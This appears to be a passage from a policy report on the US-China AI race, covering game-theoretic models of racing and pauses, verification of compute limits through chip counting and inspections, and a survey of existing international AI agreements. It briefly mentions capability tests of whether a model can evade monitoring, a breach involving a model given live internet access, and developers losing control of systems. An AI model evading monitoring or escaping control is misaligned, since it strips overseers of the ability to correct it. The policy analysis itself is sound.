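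Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They often found it hard to judge whether technical claims were true.

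The exercise shows that people with the same intelligence reports can believe they are in different games. It shows less about how a race begins, because the players started from the premise that China was racing, and they all advised the American side.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let rivals react to each other. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

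Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely players behaved at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although they had predicted safer behavior at 90%. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move mattered more. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

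These patterns were found by searching the data after the original predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show whether a shared catastrophe would make players more careful or make caution seem pointless once the other side had stopped being careful.

### What a lead is worth

In the two-country game, the case for racing depends on the payoff of 5 that a lone racer receives. If that payoff were 9, racing alone would remain tempting until the risk of catastrophe reached 60%, but if it were 3.5, the temptation would disappear once the risk reached 5%. People who disagree about racing often disagree about the value of a lead as much as about the risk of catastrophe.

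TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that some American officials believe the first country to reach AGI might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal or steal its best-kept secrets. A government that believes this is unlikely to feel safe letting a rival get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a lead also protects safety. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he urged the United States to compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead, using the time to make its systems safe. He argued that a lead would also let it negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues accept this fear as reasonable.

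The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, compared with 70% for one that is 0.3 ahead. But the runner-up may deploy its technology before it has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard waits to catch up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. More generally, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a bigger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A large American lead would therefore be safest if relations with China were fairly good, which hard competition makes less likely.

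Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and that Washington could then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it with tolerable losses. The plan also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

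James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need to destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, using a plan that nobody could test in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also questions whether an early superintelligence could neutralise an arsenal before the other side noticed and intervened. If this is right, either the United States or China could come second without much risk of invasion or nuclear defeat, though the leader might still gain a large economic or conventional military advantage.

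Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, adds that a leader who fears a disarming strike could attack a rival's AI programme to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating because superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. The larger that advantage, the more reason a rival has to go to war before it loses the race. They argue that a race would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that if states want above all to survive, they face a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) and should prefer to control development together.

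This argument is a good reply to anyone who justifies racing by the size of the prize, since a bigger prize also makes the race more dangerous. But it doesn't get either country out of the race, because in a stag hunt, a government that accepts the whole argument will still race if it expects its rival to. Some players in RAND's exercise also would not have accepted the premise that loss of control is as serious a threat as China.

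Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that moving faster could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, which a quicker and more open race might shorten. Miles Brundage replies there that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The editors observe that Kreps's case depends on openness, which competitive pressure may make less likely. A fast, secret race would have both the uncertainty Kreps warns about and the corner-cutting Brundage describes.

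### Who says there is a race?

In work on AI race rhetoric that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from public support and light regulation.

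The U.S. and Chinese governments differ in their public statements. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite reporting on its plan to lead the world in AI regulation, but also an October 2025 report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

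American policy has not always matched the talk of a race either. The US government has repeatedly relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. If it believed that coming second meant subjugation, it would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it catch up.

The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. The count of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues supports the claim that it is ahead in hardware, with an American advantage of about five to one in March 2025. But that ratio doesn't show how many months China would need to match the best American model, and Chinese developers can narrow the gap by using their chips more efficiently or buying more of them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than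 planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often misleading. Each government can therefore find evidence for whichever gap it fears.

A false belief that countries are racing to develop AI can start a real race. If Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States is racing for dominance, they have less reason to expect American restraint and more reason to speed up, which would seem to confirm the American claim that a race was already under way. Official assurances can only partly prevent this, because a government that was racing in secret would give them too. At p = 0.3 in the two-country game, each country has to believe the other is at least 50% likely to hold back before it will do so itself, and it will want evidence that is hard to fake.

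## Checking that a rival keeps its word

Suppose the United States and China both preferred mutual restraint to a race and told each other so. Each could still gain by secretly restarting its work once the other had stopped, and each would know this about the other. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A government's promise isn't believable if the government will later have a reason to break it.

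The usual remedy is verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. If each country could spot cheating early enough to respond, neither would need to trust the other. Governments seldom let the other side's inspectors in, though a country that intended to comply could do so.

### Why countries turn inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections tend to reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. In their model, one state monitors another that could arm. The monitoring state needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If each increase in access reveals a lot, no level of access meets both requirements.

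Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off between transparency and security, the two states in their model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and would never need perfect monitoring to do so. Fear of cheating therefore can't explain the lack of agreements by itself. The inspecting state also has a commitment problem, because it can't credibly promise to ignore what it has seen.

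Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the outside world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without permission.

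By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and for sites that hold other secrets. AI is a mixed case because a large data centre is hard to hide, but the software inside it is easy to copy and useful for almost anything.

The trade-off can cause problems even between parties on good terms. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic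 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Two governments might copy this arrangement and let inspectors see everything but report only whether the other side was complying. Each government would then have to trust the inspectors and believe they would keep its secrets.

### What inspectors could check

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with unusually strict checks. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building it.

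The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models far smaller than today's best.

Chips are the easiest part to count because frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised ones from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition would track new chips as they leave the factory and look for existing ones through company reports, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic,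 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned level.

The chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents. If inspectors missed one chip in a thousand and a government gathered those 20,000 chips in one place, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

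Inside a data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips. The same chips may hold company secrets, customers' data or military work, so inspecting their use would expose much more than counting them would. Inspectors could also check only the sites they know about. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government facilities exist yet, but think governments may build some as they recognise how much is at stake.

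For training runs between the two limits, inspectors would confirm that the developer was using only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. But inspectors have to understand how the model is built to recognise such a method, so they would also learn any valuable new method they found.

The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. The coalition would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But ideas leave fewer traces than chips, and interviews with staff will reveal less as AI does more of the research. According to Boston 25 News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast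 as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI.

### Why limits on training lose force

A limit on training works only while a dangerous model needs more computing than the limit allows, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without approval or monitoring. After three years, 16 chips could do in about four weeks the training that now takes them two years.

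Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

Anthropic's own figures show that a high threshold can already miss important models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of those models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish as saying that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. The draft treaty's limit is ten times lower still, so it would catch more models, but it would also miss more of them as algorithms improved.

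Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A better pretraining method would lower the loss even if it used no extra computing power.

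Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but points out that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. His comparison of OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports it, shows how much this matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
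|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan would combine several other measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up research. Auditors would work inside the companies, and a company would wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures of this kind, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But a rival government would need deep access to check them, and Coe and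 Vaynman's theory predicts that countries will refuse to give it.

Computing power still matters, even if the size of a single training run is a poor guide. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45, where research computing means the chips used to test researchers' ideas. By this formula, halving research computing would slow progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same. Tadepalli therefore favours limits on research computing. Inspectors could start by counting chips, but they would still have to distinguish those used for research from those used to serve customers.

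### How long a pause could hold

Even good monitoring takes time to detect cheating, and the other country then needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time would be available and how that would change during a pause.

One proposal Gan has in mind is Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited facilities, and research is transparent.

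In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it needs more than six months to catch up.

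If research speeds are constant, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Gan's full model allows research to accelerate, and its inputs are set so that catching up still takes 12 months.

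Now suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has 12 months, minus the time it needs to restart, to find out before the follower overtakes it. This is the response window, the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year of the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' permitted models stays the same throughout.

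The less time a country has to catch a cheating rival, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring would uncover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w.

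Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The window falls below that after month 18.9, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than the pause is worth. Gan also works out several variations:

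| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more from the pause and will give up more to protect it, but inspectors would have to verify the research too. Gan's pause is due to last 36 months. The example ends at month 31.8 because after that a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, not because cooperation breaks down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the leader would need a window of nearly 14 months, but it never has more than 12.

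Gan assumed many of the numbers behind these dates, including the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power, the game's catastrophe risks and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. Gan also had no evidence to guide the values that the countries place on survival and on control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the same example the leader would still reach the final stage of AI development first.

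Whether a pause can hold depends heavily on the assumed risks. In the game, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. Gan's simulation of the wider scenario gives 2.3% and 80%. With those figures, a leader that discovered cheating in the first few months would rather keep waiting than rejoin such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The shrinking of this window is a more reliable result than any of the dates.

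Outside estimates suggest the window may also be shorter than Gan's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, which is close to Gan's assumption, but it reports that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would do its own research at 25% of the leader's speed. Gan's follower works at only 13%. In a variation where it works at 27%, the pause can hold only until month 8.

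The cost of monitoring in the game includes resources but not the secrets that inspections expose. If losing those secrets mattered as much to a government as the resources it spent, its cost would double, and by Gan's figures the pause could not start. But if both countries stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need such a limit on chips, or much cheaper monitoring.

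### How an agreement would end

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits in place until superintelligence can be made safe, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expert agreement that the methods work. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI development by other means.

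Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on training but expects weaker enforcement. In this scenario, no country can switch off another's AI systems, and governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Such governments will want to know how they can leave the agreement. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. These treaties mainly cover the case where one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

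Finke compares possible exit conditions on four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A condition such as expert agreement that AI is safe might track the danger well, but governments could dispute the experts' judgment. Everyone can tell when a deadline has passed, but the danger may be just as great then.

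Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. A country could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead.

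The draft treaty gives researchers more time, but it requires governments to give up a valuable technology until scientists solve a problem of unknown difficulty. Meanwhile, cheating becomes easier as algorithms improve. A fixed term limits how long governments are exposed to these risks, and Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart for the same reason. But as Finke acknowledges, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. The safer choice depends on whether governments could renew a short agreement more easily than they could maintain a long one.

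### Is counting chips enough?

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. A country cheating on a large scale would have to obtain, house and power thousands of traceable chips without anyone noticing. Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every attempt. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, so poor relations need not prevent an agreement.

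A sceptic can reply that deterrence is a low standard when the stakes are this high. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of Gan's pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Compliance is also harder to check because AI chips have valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma of governments that want to curb military competition over a technology without losing its civilian uses. A country that keeps millions of chips to serve customers could turn some of them to secret training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use, as they propose, might let a country that cheated move too quickly for others to stop it. If governments dismantled the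 chips and the factories that make them, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose much of the AI they use now.

Delay also strengthens the sceptics' case, because chips spread, secret sites become more likely and each chip can do more as algorithms improve. Buildings, power lines and chip shipments are easiest to check from outside, but they are becoming a poorer guide to what a country's AI can do. Code and internal test results are a better guide, but they are what each side most wants to hide. If the great powers repeat what they did with warships, their first verified agreement will limit something large that each can count for itself, such as the biggest data centres, and will not restrict algorithms.

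## What existing international AI agreements require

No international agreement on AI limits which systems countries may build or provides for inspections. Governments have agreed on one treaty, which is not yet in force, and on several voluntary arrangements that mostly concern research, testing and general principles. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Members | US position | Duties before a crisis | Duties during a crisis | Enforcement |
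|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binding once in force | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; exchange information | None specific | Reports to other parties; negotiation of disputes |
| Summit declarations: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Voluntary | 29, 28, about 60 and 91 countries and organisations | Endorsed all but Paris | Shared aims only | None | None |
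| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | 20 companies | Not a party, but most leading American developers are | Publish a safety framework; hold back models that are too risky | None towards other governments | Publicity |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Voluntary | G7 countries and the EU; developers can take part | Helped to launch it | Test models, manage risks, publish reports | Developers should work towards sharing information on incidents | Publicity |
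| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Voluntary | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Founding member | Cooperation on testing methods | None | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | UN resolution that creates no duties for states | 40 experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN members | Voted against appointing the panel | None for governments | None | None |

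Almost nothing in the existing agreements applies once a crisis has begun. Of the five tasks of joint preparedness, governments have made the most progress on shared risk assessment and some on common testing. They have done little about incident notification and have not agreed on a joint response or limits on development.

### What governments do together voluntarily

The fullest shared assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023. Chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, but doesn't recommend policies. Thirty-three countries contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). About 30 countries and international organisations,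 including China, Britain and the EU, backed the second edition in February 2026. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

The report can still draw on published American research without Washington's support. Information that only the US government and American companies have, such as test results for unreleased models, will be harder to get.

The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay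 voted against.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, and Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported no binding result. A second is due in New York in May 2027 (王 and 陈, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026).

More than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent in written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore come to a universal forum mainly to get more AI. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring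 the World Together on AI?*

A smaller group, the network of national AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, has run joint tests of AI models. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the network's name and adopted the title listed in the table. Members are not required to test models, accept each other's results or share their findings.

The G7's Hiroshima process comes closest to covering incident notification. Under its code of conduct, developers should work towards sharing information on incidents, including with governments. The code sets no deadline and doesn't specify whom to tell, so OpenAI could take four weeks to warn Australia without clearly departing from it.

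The summit declarations require even less. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was about inclusive and sustainable AI and included no such thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. No country had broken a legal duty, and there was no procedure for following up on the Seoul commitment.

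The United States rejoined the signatories with the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which China, Russia and most large economies also signed (ThePrint, 2026). Eighty-six countries and two organisations signed at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

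### The only treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. As GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains, countries outside Europe can join the organisation's treaties, so the Convention could become a global standard. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed it.

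After signing a treaty, a country must ratify it to become a party, usually with its parliament's approval. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. If the four remaining ratifications had come on 5 December 2026, the Convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, and the first parties would have had until 2029 to report on what they had done.

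Few signatories have ratified the Convention, partly because parliaments are slow. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of members that would begin once the Convention was in force. The Conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the text and gradually build up expectations. Signatories can already say they support the first binding AI treaty without ratifying it. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio discusses, calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because its form is binding but its effect so far is mostly to send a signal. Signing does have some legal effect, since a signatory must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

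The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the full text of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses, though it need not ban any. It must set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home. It must also report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that.

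The Convention's requirements are looser for private companies than for public authorities. A party must apply the Convention to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, but it can either apply the Convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", a choice it announces in a declaration. Norway has said it will apply the rules to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States had made no declaration by October and need not make one unless it ratifies. During the negotiations, it wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a party opted in.

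The exemptions remove much of what matters for frontier AI:

- A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law, including human rights law.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- The Convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

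A government could train a model for cyberattacks without applying the Convention to it. A company's unreleased model would usually fall under the research exemption.

Lawyers could dispute whether the research exemption covers the model behind the Medicare breach. One could argue that giving it live internet access created a risk to people's rights, and another that a portal full of aggregate statistics posed no such risk. One duty applies even if the research is exempt. Parties must exchange information about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. But they do so "as appropriate", and the text sets no deadline and names no office to contact. Even if the Convention had been in force in June 2026 and the United States had ratified it, it would probably not have obliged anyone to warn Australia,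 which hasn't signed.

The Convention's enforcement is equally light. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice. McBride and Thierer, two American critics of AI treaties, complained that proposals like this one offer principles with little clarity about how to carry them out. The Convention's text supports that criticism, at least in its treatment of companies.

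### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The commitments companies made in Seoul look more demanding than anything governments have accepted for themselves. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to say in it which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories, so eight of the 20 had not published one by then, though this was the easiest commitment to meet.

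There is more detailed evidence on similar promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues divided eight commitments into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

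This method measures openness as well as performance. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. The low scores therefore don't prove that companies broke their promises, but they do mean that a foreign government that wanted to rely on those promises often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them.

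High scores are also hard to interpret. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities may do so because it promised to, or because it would have done so anyway to protect its business.

### Many members or demanding terms

By the 1990s some political scientists had noticed that countries comply with most of their international agreements, even when nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Countries comply easily with shallow agreements because these require little change. A deeper agreement brings larger gains, but each member also gains more by cheating, so the agreement needs stronger enforcement.

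By this standard, the EU's ratification of the Convention is a shallow commitment. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations concerning private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, almost three months before the Convention opened for signature. Ratification may make that law harder to weaken later, but it required little that the EU was not already doing. The New Delhi declaration is shallower still, because a government could hardly violate it.

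In a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examined how an agreement's depth depends on who joins. Adding members usually brings in governments that want less, and if everyone has to agree on the terms, the least willing member sets them. Suppose that five countries would accept at most 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 units of safety effort, that an agreement requires the same effort from every member, and that countries outside it make none.

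| Members, starting with the most willing | Duty that all accept | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Three members achieve more than three times as much as all five. Research on AI risks is roughly a summation good, so the smaller group is clearly better for it. But containment of dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link good, so the total is the wrong measure. Even a deep agreement achieves little containment if it leaves out the United States. The Convention's negotiators accommodated the United States by letting each party decide how to cover private companies.

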